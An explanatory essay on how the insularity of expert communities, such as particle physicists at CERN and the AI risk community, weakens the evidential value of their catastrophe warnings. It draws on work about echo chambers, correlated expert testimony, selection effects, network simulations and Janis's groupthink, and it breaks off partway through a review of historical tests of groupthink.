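# How the insularity of an expert community affects the credibility of its warnings of catastrophe

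## What makes an expert community insular, and why does it matter for warnings of catastrophe?

An expert community is insular to the degree that its members collaborate, publish, recruit and take funding within their own circle. Most specialised fields are a little insular, usually without causing harm that outsiders would notice. Insularity matters more when the community makes a catastrophic risk claim, meaning a claim that some event or technology could kill a large share of humanity or do comparable harm. A minister who hears the warning cannot check the physics or biology herself, so she has to rely on the people who know the subject best. Those people may also have trained one another, reviewed one another's papers and funded one another's work. If twenty of them agree, they may have reached the same conclusion independently, or they may all be repeating a single judgement.

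*Experts* (Goldman 2001) asks how laypeople should evaluate expert testimony and decide which of two or more rival experts deserves more belief. The minister's problem is harder, since an insular community may have no rivals who know the subject. She needs the twenty to be independent of one another. Two experts are independent to the extent that one could be wrong without the other being wrong for the same reason. Insularity reduces independence, by an amount that can be estimated using the mathematics of dependent testimony, and it can also make the community's work harder for outsiders to inspect.

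### The components of insularity

People who collaborate closely come to share data, methods and assumptions, so a mistake in a shared assumption turns up in everybody's papers. Extra rounds of checking may help less than expected. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017) describes a case from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. One of its magnet units exploded during a test in 2007 because the designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, as had four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002.

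A private vocabulary saves time among colleagues, but outsiders have to learn the terms before they can judge the claims, and a term's definition may include a contested assumption. Every science has jargon, but it is worrying when a claim stops being convincing once someone restates it in ordinary words.

Shared funding mostly affects which studies get done. A funder who already believes in a danger will tend to pay for studies of its mechanism and remedies, and fewer people will earn a living by looking for reasons to doubt it. The literature can then favor the funder's view even if every researcher is honest. An outsider who reads all of it still won't know what the unfunded studies would have found.

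Recruitment by belief is easier to miss. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen imagines a believer in the Paleo diet who gathers a group of trusted peers because they believe in it too. Their agreement is little evidence for the diet, even if each of them reached the belief alone, because only believers were admitted. This is a selection effect, in which a group agrees because people join or stay only if they already hold its view. Talking to the members one by one will not reveal it, because each of them may reason perfectly well.

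When a community publishes in its own venues, laypeople lose one of the signals they use to decide whom to trust. Journals send papers to referees who may have no stake in them, and readers who cannot judge the work can at least rely on that review, as they do on licences, examinations and university appointments. A community that publishes on its own forums may also lose touch with relevant work elsewhere. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in Transformer, whose main funder also pays for research in the field, reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers who bypass the mainstream AI venues reinvent existing methods.

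Social ties such as friendship, marriage and shared houses make dissent harder, since a member who rejects the group's central claim may lose friends. They also make disinterested referees hard to find. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and the anthropologist Sharon Traweek described the profession as a restrictive, cohesive community. Johnson concludes that it might be impossible to find a particle physicist outside the wider circle of friends around a disputed experiment.

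These components can occur separately. Particle physicists know one another well, yet they publish in ordinary journals and take public money from many governments. Several of the components occur together in the AI risk community, which consists of the researchers, funders and organisations whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues that found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

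### Bubbles and echo chambers

A community can be insular because it leaves out outsiders' views or because it teaches its members not to believe them. Nguyen calls the first kind an epistemic bubble, a network that leaves out some relevant voices, often by accident. One example is a circle of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics who keep one another informed about opera and avant-garde art but entirely miss that their country is sliding into fascism. No single member is at fault, since the problem is a gap in what the network covers.

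Members of an echo chamber regard outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest and place unusually high trust in insiders. To belong, a person must accept a set of core beliefs, including the reasons for distrusting outsiders. In many echo chambers, the leaders also protect the group's beliefs by predicting that outsiders will attack them. When the attack comes, it seems to confirm the leaders' foresight. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this defence evidential preemption.

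Hearing a missing argument can burst a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may change nothing or may strengthen the belief. A community's response to a competent critic is therefore revealing for someone who has to judge its warning. Members of a bubble have no prepared reason to dismiss the critic and may answer the argument, while members of an echo chamber will explain the critic away.

Real experts also distrust outsiders, and often should. An epidemiologist need not weigh every blog post about vaccines. Nguyen describes echo chambers as parasitic on this ordinary and necessary kind of trust, and locates the fault in discrediting people solely for being outsiders, regardless of what they know. Experts who say their critics have not studied the problem may be describing them fairly or dismissing them by reflex, and one has to look at the particular critics to find out. The charge of insularity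 can be abused in the same way. Nguyen points out that some echo chambers dismiss climate scientists by claiming that their separate findings all come from a single source, and so give independent testimony far too little weight.

Philosophers disagree about whether closed networks can ever be good for the people in them. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues, against Jennifer Lackey among others, that bubbles and echo chambers are intrinsically problematic and that people in one should try to escape. The minister doesn't need to settle that dispute, because even if a bubble serves its members well by keeping out noise, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

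### Why catastrophe claims resist checking

People usually come to trust a profession by its results. A layperson who cannot follow the calculations can still see that bridges stand and patients recover. Laypeople cannot judge a warning of catastrophe this way, because the event has not happened and waiting for it would defeat the purpose of the warning. If precautions then prevent the catastrophe, the warning looks like a false alarm.

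Other evidence is thin as well. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Huw Price (2022) observes that catastrophic risks from new technology are likely to be novel, rare and difficult to study. Scientists therefore have few data and must speculate. Few outsiders have studied these risks. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched a bibliographic database for every document that mentions global catastrophic risk or existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers). They found 3,437 documents, about 10 from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023. These counts overstate the size of the field, because some of the documents mention the terms in passing or use them in another sense.

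Insularity also makes an expert community's reassurances hard for outsiders to judge. When people asked whether particle colliders might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth, physicists answered in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could reach the necessary energies. Two teams showed in 2001 that, under certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider could. A CERN group replied in 2003 that such black holes would rapidly evaporate through Hawking radiation, an effect that no experiment had confirmed. A pioneer of the theory questioned it the next year, and by 2008 CERN was relying on a new argument from astrophysics to reach the same verdict. As Johnson recounts, all five members of CERN's safety group came from its own theory division, and the CERN physicist John Ellis later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion", because the same cosmic-ray argument answered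 every new speculation. Ellis may well have been right, and the collider has run for years without harm, but a layperson had no way to tell whether his conclusion was sound.

Johnson also points out that when experts compute a very small probability, the chance that they have made a mistake can be many times larger. Suppose they put a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in ten thousand. The possible flaw alone then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, which is a hundred times their estimate. The overall risk therefore depends mostly on how likely the experts are to have erred together.

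An outsider's disbelief can also be biased. Johnson's earlier *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) collects psychological evidence that people tend to neglect unlikely risks, particularly unprecedented ones.

### False alarms and dismissed warnings

A government that hears a warning can err by acting on a false alarm or by dismissing a true one. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the virus behind the pandemic of 1918–1919. President Ford dedicated $135 million to vaccines for the entire American population. About 40 million people received one, but the epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer signal appeared, but the committee never really discussed the idea. Hansen and Tickner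 class the case as a genuine false alarm in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency.

Still, the decision was not obviously foolish. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed about 70,000 and 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. Under a simple rule, a government should act when p × L > C, where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss that action would prevent and C is the cost of acting. By that rule, $135 million was worth spending if the probability of a similar pandemic was above roughly 2 per cent, using the 1957 loss, or 3.5 per cent, using the 1968 loss. This calculation counts only money and generously assumes that vaccination would have prevented the whole loss.

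The opposite error can do far more harm. On 13 November 1985, an eruption of Colombia's Nevado del Ruiz volcano sent mudflows down its valleys and killed about 23,000 people, most of them in the town of Armero. According to the US National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991), the risk of such an eruption was common knowledge among those who had studied it, but Armero's officials seem never to have understood the danger to their town.

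Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and found that only four met their definition of a false alarm. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science remained unsettled. Their definition required that a regulator had acted and that later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. It therefore excluded scares that no regulator acted on, such as the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The result suggests that regulators seldom overreact, but it can't be used to estimate how many warnings are false.

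When the loss L is the death of much of humanity, the rule p × L > C seems to justify almost any cost C at almost any probability p. Every group that names a large enough L can use the same reasoning, and governments cannot act on all their warnings. The size of the threatened harm is a good reason to investigate a warning early and on weak evidence, but someone still has to estimate p, and outsiders often have to rely mostly on the credibility of the people who issue the warning.

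### What "they are a clique" does and does not show

Critics of a warning sometimes only point out that the people behind it are a clique. Treating this as a refutation commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. Klement (2002) explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that even a thoroughly bad origin does not make a belief false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time. To infer from a belief's origin that it is false, one would have to show that the process behind it is anti-reliable, meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Such processes are rare.

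An expert community's insularity can undermine much of a layperson's case for believing its warnings. The layperson reasons that the experts believe a warning, that the best explanation is that they have competently examined the evidence, and that the warning is therefore probably true. This is an argument from the origin of a belief, and Klement shows that a rival account of the origin is a legitimate reply to it. If recruitment of people who already believe the claim, or pressure to conform, explains the agreement better than competent examination does, the argument from agreement fails. The claim then keeps whatever support its other evidence gives it.

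The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) that the origin of a belief is often very informative when there isn't overwhelming independent evidence. A friend who says that the CIA is tapping his phone becomes less believable once you learn that he has persecutory delusions, though the CIA might still be listening. With smoking, there is such evidence. German scientists of the Nazi era were among the first to link smoking with cancer, and the tobacco industry later used that history against smoking bans, but the history is irrelevant because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful.

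Most catastrophe claims fall somewhere between the smoking data and the friend's suspicion. Outsiders can usually inspect the argument, but there is seldom anything that settles the matter. The charge of cliquishness therefore counts for more when a warning rests on the authority of the people who issue it than when they have given reasons that others can test.

### Why new fields start closed

Some insularity has an innocent explanation. When only a handful of people work on a question, they have to write with, review and hire one another. Jehn and colleagues, several of whom work in the field they describe, found signs of this in research on global catastrophe. The literature began with narrow, mostly philosophical discussions. In some subfields a small group of authors still writes the majority of the documents, and many of the most prolific have worked at one of four institutes. Authors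 in the United States and Britain contribute around 60 per cent of the publications, and no journal serves the whole field. But the range of topics has widened as the literature has grown, a pattern they also note in other young fields.

Outsiders can also keep a community insular by avoiding its subject. Andrew Critch and David Krueger suggested in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that science fiction and sensational press coverage had deterred some academics from writing about existential risk from AI. Price calls the general mechanism a reputation trap: anyone who approaches a disreputable subject with an open mind risks their standing, so qualified people stay away. Price has a stake in the argument, having co-founded a Cambridge centre that set out to make the study of neglected risks more respectable. Price's main example is also awkward for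 the argument, because it is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can occur at or near room temperature, which most physicists still reject. Price also grants that fringe proposals have failed far more often than they have succeeded. The absence of outside experts may mean either that they looked into a warning and found nothing or that they never looked.

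## How much is agreement worth when the experts are not independent?

Suppose the minister thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a new technology poses a grave danger, and ten experts then warn her that it does. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how far she should change her mind. For each expert she needs a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that expert is to give the warning if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose the ratio is three for every expert, so each warning is informative but far from decisive.

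A probability of 1 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 99, and each independent warning triples those odds. One warning raises them to 3 to 99, a probability of about 2.9 per cent, and five raise them to 243 to 99, or about 71 per cent. Ten warnings multiply the original odds by 3^10 = 59,049, so the minister should then be about 99.8 per cent sure that the danger is real.

But if nine of the ten read the tenth expert's report and repeated its conclusion, she has heard only one judgement. The odds then triple only once, and her probability should rise no higher than 2.9 per cent. If the ten belong to a society that admits only people who already believe in the danger, they would have warned her whether or not it was real. Their agreement then barely changes the odds, and her probability should stay at about 1 per cent. She might hear the same ten speeches whether the experts judged independently,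 repeated one report or were admitted because they already believed.

### The effective number of experts

Most communities lie somewhere between full independence and mere repetition. The effective number of experts is the number of fully independent experts whose agreement would carry as much information as that of the actual, correlated group. A standard formula from statistics gives it as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

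where n is the number of experts and r is the average correlation of their errors. If r is 0, one expert's mistake tells you nothing about another's. If r is 1, they all make the same mistakes.

The formula follows from a model in which each expert estimates some quantity, such as the number of deaths an accident would cause, with an error of variance σ². A share r of that variance comes from something all the experts have in common, such as a flawed data set, and the rest is particular to each expert. When the minister averages the n estimates, the individual errors tend to cancel and their variance shrinks to (1 − r)σ²/n, but the variance of the common error stays at rσ². An average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m, so setting this equal to the sum of the other two variances and solving for m gives the effective number.

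If the correlation between experts' judgments is 0.3, the agreement of 100 experts is worth about as much as that of 3.3 independent ones. Adding more experts barely raises this number, because it cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

| Average correlation of errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
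| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

In a community of 100 experts with a correlation of 0.3, recruiting another 900 people like its present members would barely raise the effective number of experts, while lowering the correlation to 0.1 would nearly triple it. In the minister's case, ten experts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.7 independent experts, which raises her probability to roughly 16 per cent. A hundred such experts would raise it only to about 27 per cent. Both percentages are rough because the formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, and she is hearing yes-or-no warnings.

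The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate and that the listener takes a plain average of their estimates. Someone who knew which experts had trained together could do better by giving each cluster less weight. Using the formula also requires knowing r, which nobody knows for a catastrophe that has never happened, because errors can't be identified until the truth is known. One could estimate r from how often the same experts have been wrong together on related questions, but the 0.3 used here is only an illustration.

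The correlation r is between the experts' errors, not their beliefs. The difference matters because accurate experts will often agree simply by being accurate. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright 2024) shows what can go wrong when a proof starts from the correlation of beliefs. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén had tried to prove that agreement is more reliable among experts who decide more autonomously. His proof assumed that autonomous and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a true hypothesis. Dependent experts agree more often overall, so this assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false hypotheses. Assuming instead that the groups are equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis reverses the result.

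Wright still thinks autonomy is valuable because experts with different skills and background knowledge can criticise a hypothesis from more directions, and a group that uses all those criticisms is less likely to accept an error. Ten identical experts would tend to miss the same errors, even if they decided separately.

### Followers who choose their leader

Goldman, who treats agreement among experts as only one of five kinds of evidence open to a layperson, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let X be the guru, Y a follower and H the claim. The likelihood ratio for their joint belief is the product of two ratios:

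[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

The left-hand ratio is what the guru's opinion is worth alone. A blind follower always agrees with the guru, whether the claim is true or false, so the right-hand ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement adds nothing. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru only 80 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent, if the rate is the same for true claims as for false ones. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

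Y's opinion does add something if Y could have noticed a mistake that X missed. Y might have run a separate experiment, or listened to X's reasons and then thought of and answered objections that X had never considered. A small group of people who work like this can outweigh a much larger group that doesn't. Goldman gives the example of creationists, who he assumes depend more heavily on their opinion leaders than evolutionary biologists do. On that assumption, creationists would not become more credible than the biologists by outnumbering them.

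The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people are entitled to presume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often been influenced by the same third expert, even if they have never influenced each other. Money can also be a common influence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows that a drug company paid for a report can therefore guess its verdict fairly well before reading it.

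Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle that wholly dependent opinions add nothing. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, recount Coady's example of a weather forecaster whose sensible followers believe the forecasts because they know the forecaster's record. These followers may be bad at meteorology but still good at judging forecasters. Learning that they trust tomorrow's forecast should therefore make a listener who is unsure how good the forecaster is more confident in it.

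Coady does find some truth in Goldman's principle, and uses economists' work on information cascades to explain it. In a cascade, people decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones chose. Once a few have made the same choice, the next person can reasonably copy them, even against their own private information. Everyone after that may also be acting reasonably, but their choices provide no new information.

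The philosopher Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013. She argued that a person can rely on someone else completely and still do so autonomously, by assessing the source's reliability and watching for contrary evidence, and that an opinion formed this way does add support. The opinion of someone who merely repeats a source does not, but Lackey attributed this to that person's irrationality and saw no need for a special principle about dependence.

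Barnett replies in *Belief Dependence* that the value of agreement depends on whether an observer could have predicted it. Suppose two students, Beth and Chad, each get five out of six logic problems right. If they independently reach the same answer, the probability that it is correct is 25/26, or about 96 per cent. If Chad blindly copied Beth, the probability is 83 per cent, the same as for Beth's answer alone. If Chad copied the answer but checked it, with an even chance of catching any mistake and no chance of spoiling a correct answer, the probability is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. But if Chad always checks and never changes anything, his checking gives the observer no additional evidence.

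Barnett applies the same reasoning to followers who vet their leader. If the observer doesn't yet know what Chad thinks of Beth, seeing him copy her is new evidence, because it shows that he thinks well of her. If the observer already knows that Chad trusts Beth, the copying adds nothing. So the minister should count discerning followers as a reference for their leader, but she shouldn't count that reference again each time they endorse one of the leader's claims.

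Experts' judgments can be completely dependent even if the experts have never met. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people determine the sex of chickens by the same method, which is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies it. When they all look at one chicken and call it male, the probability that it is male is 90 per cent, the same as if only one of them had looked. Graduates of the same training programme who work at many different institutions could be in a similar position if they all assess a danger with the method the programme taught them.

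The value of a follower's vetting depends on her standards, which in a closed community may come from the leader. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, makes this point against the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's theory that a person may defer to an authority if she conscientiously judges that the resulting beliefs will survive her own careful reflection better than beliefs she forms by herself. Lackey objects that a member of a cult or a white supremacist group could meet this condition, because the group has shaped the beliefs with which she reflects. The more insular the community, the more likely its members' beliefs are to survive reflection. So when a member truthfully tells the minister that she has thought hard about the danger and still believes in it, her statement is weaker evidence than it seems.

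### Agreement produced by selection

Copying and shared training make people agree after they join a community, but selection brings together people who already agreed, as with Nguyen's Paleo dieters.

Their views are still some evidence, but the minister cannot tell how much without knowing how many people considered the claim and rejected it. Suppose that an expert who looks into the matter has a 30 per cent chance of becoming convinced if the danger is real and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. Each convinced expert triples the odds, as before, and each unconvinced one multiplies them by 70/90. If ten experts became convinced and 44 others looked at the same evidence and did not, the verdicts roughly cancel out, and the minister's estimate should return to about 1 per cent. But she is likely to hear only from the ten, who have founded a society and asked to meet her, while the 44 have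 gone back to their other work.

Selection continues after people join. Members who stop believing in the danger have less reason to stay, and those who hire and promote may see doubt as a sign of poor judgement. Surveys of current members exclude everyone who has left, so the measured consensus may grow stronger over the years even if no individual has become more confident.

Arguments go through a similar filter. In an essay about high estimates of the risk from AI, Nuño, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, writes that a small and intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing arguments for the danger, and that no community has put the same effort into arguments against it. One of Nuño's fellow forecasters compared this to Christian theology, where full-time apologists far outnumber full-time opponents, so the balance of argument can seem to favor Christianity even to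 a fair-minded reader. People who find the case for AI risk absurd when they first hear it rarely stay in the field for years to argue against it. They raise quick objections, to which the community has good answers, and move on to other work. Their case might be much stronger if they worked on it for years.

This can also explain how a community persuades newcomers one at a time. Each newcomer arrives with their own objection, and a well-prepared member can answer it. Members never have to answer all the objections together, or the strongest version of any of them.

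The same forecaster conceded that people once compiled similar collections of ready answers to creationists, and that those people were right. We should expect a one-sided literature whenever only one side cares enough to write, whether or not that side is correct. Such one-sidedness only weakens the inference from "the believers win the arguments" to "the believers are right". Nuño did not dismiss the risk, and estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10 per cent.

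### Can isolation help a community find the truth?

Dependence among scientists makes their agreement less valuable to a listener, but it can also affect whether they reach the truth in the first place. Some separation between them may help. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, studied this with computer simulations, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

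*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes a medical version of the model, in which doctors choose between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. The doctors start with random degrees of confidence in the new treatment. In each round, those who favour it try it on patients while the rest use the old one. All of them then revise their confidence using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If everyone gives up on the new treatment, nobody collects more data on it, so if it was better, the community never finds out.

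This can easily happen through bad luck. In about a quarter of trials with ten patients, a treatment that works 55 per cent of the time will fail more often than it succeeds. If every doctor hears every result, a few unlucky early trials can discourage all of them at once. If each hears only from two neighbours in a ring, bad results spread slowly, and somebody is likely to keep testing long enough to get better ones. Zollman found that communities whose members saw fewer of one another's results could be more reliable, but took longer to settle on an answer.

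The effect turned out to be fragile. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2015), Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations and found that Zollman's results did not hold when they changed the theories' relative success rates or the size of the network. The differences between networks also disappeared in a similar, later model. Sparse communication helps when the problem is hard, meaning that the difference between the options is small and data are scarce. With 1,000 patients in each trial, fewer than one trial in a thousand would show the better treatment failing more often than it succeeded, so there would be few misleading results to guard against.

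Isolation helps the simulated doctors only because they get new results in every round, which eventually correct their early mistakes. People who study a catastrophe that has never happened may wait indefinitely for a correction, so isolation may not help them, even though their problem may seem to be the hard kind because there are so few data.

The models do give a reason to tolerate closed groups. A group with few links to the mainstream can keep investigating an idea that everyone else dropped too early, and so preserve a correct minority view. The benefit comes from having few outside links. Dense ties within the group are still a drawback, because a misleading result reaches all its members at once, as it does in the fully connected community.

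*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) adds to the model scientists who want to agree with their neighbours, and considers several networks, including one of two tightly knit groups joined by a single link. Wanting to agree generally makes it harder for the scientists to reach an accurate consensus, and it can leave them permanently divided. In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), scientists with no wish to conform still become lastingly divided when they discount evidence from people whose beliefs differ from their own.

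Replication within the group doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (*Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, 2019) simulated a community that keeps testing new statistical models against its current favourite. The community could fail to settle on the truth even when its results were reproducible. Communities that mixed several research strategies did best across the study's measures of success.

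A government therefore has reason to want some isolated groups to exist, including groups it doesn't believe. Isolation protects false ideas as well as true ones, so a warning's survival in a closed community is weak evidence that it is correct.

### Evidence that survives dependence

The number of people who accept an argument doesn't affect how good it is. If the minister's own advisers can follow the community's reasoning, they can assess it without working out how many independent opinions the community's agreement represents. Lackey recommends treating experts as advisers in any case, and rejects the idea that an expert's word should replace the listener's other evidence.

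The philosopher Joseph Raz, whose argument Lackey sets out before criticising it, would call this a mistake. If an authority is right more often than you are, you substitute a worse judgement for a better one every time you overrule it, so you would do best to defer completely. But to apply this argument, you must already know that the authority is more reliable than you on the question at hand, and with unprecedented catastrophes there is no record of success to show that. The minister's advisers still have to remember that the arguments reaching them have passed through the filter Nuño describes, and that the best objections may not have been written down yet.

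A member's defection can be much stronger evidence than a member's continued agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that a member of the community has a 2 per cent chance of publicly abandoning the warning if the danger is real and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. A member who keeps warning then multiplies the odds of danger by 98/90, or about 1.09, while one who recants divides them by five. It would take about nineteen loyal members to offset that single defection, even if they were all independent. The same asymmetry will appear wherever members are very likely to keep warning whether or not the danger is real.

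The defector's reasons matter, though. People also leave communities because they have quarrelled with a colleague or found a better-paid job, which happens about as often when the danger is real as when it isn't. A defector who can explain what is wrong with a particular premise has given the minister something she can check.

For the same reason, the most valuable supporters of a warning are converts who had no reason to join. In *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, Bennington (2020) argues that an expert's change of mind can carry extra weight if it appears to rest on evidence and the expert shows no sign of cognitive bias. One of Bennington's examples is the physicist Richard Muller, a former climate sceptic who came to accept that humans are the main cause of global warming. His agreement was informative because few people would have predicted it.

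Willingness to suffer for a new belief is a less certain sign. Bennington discusses the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, whose colleagues have criticised him for defending the idea that a piece of an alien craft may be in the solar system. Loeb may be following the evidence despite the criticism, but a radical theory also brings fame. The converts who become known can also be a selected group, since a community has good reason to publicise the outsiders it persuades and little reason to record those who listened and remained unconvinced.

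Barnett's work suggests looking for agreement between people who seldom make the same mistakes. If Beth and Chad are good at different kinds of problem, or if they enjoy contradicting each other, they will rarely agree on a wrong answer. When they do agree, their answer deserves more than the 96 per cent confidence appropriate for two equally accurate students who are independent. Their errors are negatively correlated, so the formula for the effective number counts two such experts as more than two. A warning that a community's members and its habitual critics both endorse would be evidence of this kind.

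## Do closed groups reach worse conclusions?

A closed group's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but the group might still be right as often as anyone else. To find out whether closed groups make more mistakes, researchers have reexamined disastrous government decisions, given small groups of students problems to solve, and checked thousands of published biomedical claims against automated experiments.

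### Janis's theory of groupthink

After the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, President Kennedy asked, "How could we have been so stupid?" The psychologist Irving Janis took up the question in *Groupthink*, a 1971 article in Psychology Today. Kennedy's advisers were some of the most talented people ever to serve in an American government, so stupidity didn't explain the failure. After reading hundreds of documents about the Bay of Pigs and other fiascos, Janis blamed groupthink, his name for a group's pursuit of agreement at the expense of critical appraisal.

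*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out Janis's full theory of groupthink before criticising it. Janis thought cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. In his theory, structural faults make groupthink more likely: the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a favourite solution, it has no methodical way of weighing options, or its members have similar backgrounds and ideologies. Stress also makes it more likely, especially when members see little hope of improving on the leader's solution or when recent failures have lowered their self-esteem. Under these conditions, members seek agreement for its own sake and the group develops up to eight symptoms, which Janis illustrated with episodes from the Bay of Pigs, Pearl Harbor and the Vietnam War.

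| Symptom | One of Janis's examples |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Admiral Kimmel, the commander at Pearl Harbor, joked about the missing Japanese aircraft carriers while they were steaming toward him |
| Collective rationalisation | When someone asked what would happen if six weeks of bombing did not bring North Vietnam to peace talks, the answer was that another four weeks would |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Kennedy let Senator Fulbright state his misgivings about invading Cuba, then moved to the next item without asking for reactions |
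| Stereotypes of opponents | Kennedy's advisers believed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack |
| Pressure on dissenters | President Johnson greeted a doubter on his staff as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" |
| Self-censorship | Arthur Schlesinger objected to the Cuban invasion in a memorandum but kept his objections to himself in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and his two most senior cabinet members had very different assumptions about the invasion plan, but the meetings went on as if everyone agreed |
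| Self-appointed "mindguards" | Robert Kennedy took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him to stop pressing his objections |

A group with most of these symptoms tends to decide badly. It considers only a few options, doesn't reconsider the ones it has rejected, makes little use of experts and has no plan if things go wrong.

The people Janis studied, such as Kimmel and Kennedy's advisers, were too complacent and ignored dangers. If a community's warnings of catastrophe were wrong, it would be exaggerating a danger, which an illusion of invulnerability can't explain. The theory applies more directly to experts who reassure the public. But self-censorship and pressure on dissenters can protect any shared belief, including the belief that a disaster is coming.

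A more serious problem is how Janis chose his cases. He began with four decisions he already knew had ended badly: the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam. He compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and later added the Watergate cover-up as another fiasco. Anyone who searches the records of a known disaster for suppressed doubts will probably find some, because most large decisions have doubters. To learn whether the symptoms cause disasters, researchers would also need to know how often groups with the same symptoms decide well.

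Janis's most informative comparison is between Kennedy's handling of the 1961 Cuban invasion and the 1962 missile crisis, because essentially the same people took part in both. They were presumably about as friendly in 1962 as in 1961, but Kennedy had changed how they worked. Janis drew many of his recommendations from the two successful cases he studied, including inviting outside experts to challenge the core members, having several groups work separately on the same question, and keeping the leader's preferences out of the early discussion. If groupthink explains the different outcomes in Cuba, the procedures probably mattered more than the friendships.

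### Tests on historical decisions

Other researchers have since reanalysed Janis's cases and added new ones, and *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews their work. In 1989 Clark McCauley looked for the conditions that best distinguished the groupthink decisions from the others. He split the missile crisis into two decisions, because Kennedy's group had quickly settled on a tough military response and only afterwards considered carefully what form it should take. Counting the first as groupthink gave six groupthink decisions and two good ones. The best predictors of groupthink were insulation, a leader who promoted a particular solution, and members with similar backgrounds.

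All eight groups were cohesive, so cohesion could not predict which would succumb. McCauley had no uncohesive group for comparison, so this doesn't prove that cohesion is harmless. With only eight decisions and eight possible conditions, some of the pattern could easily be chance.

McCauley also considered whether the members believed in what they agreed to. In the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, people went along in public without accepting the majority's view in private. In the other four groupthink decisions, they had come to believe it. An anonymous survey might uncover doubts like Schlesinger's, but it would find no doubts in a group whose members had persuaded one another.

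Esser considers a 1992 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues the most rigorous of the historical tests. The study covered Janis's seven cases and three more that he had suggested as candidates: Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany, President Ford's attempt to rescue the crew of the captured ship Mayaguez, and President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Working from books and articles about each decision, raters sorted a fixed set of descriptions by how well they fit the group, a method called a Q sort. The researchers then compared each group's profile with an ideal profile of groupthink and with ideal profiles of careful decision-making.

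Tetlock and colleagues confirmed Janis's classification of the original seven cases. They classed appeasement as groupthink, but not the two rescue attempts. They also used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each condition in the theory led to the next. Structural and procedural faults were strongly linked to the pursuit of agreement, while cohesion and stressful circumstances were only weakly linked to it. The model combined insulation with other faults, such as biased leadership, so it cannot show how much insulation contributed by itself.

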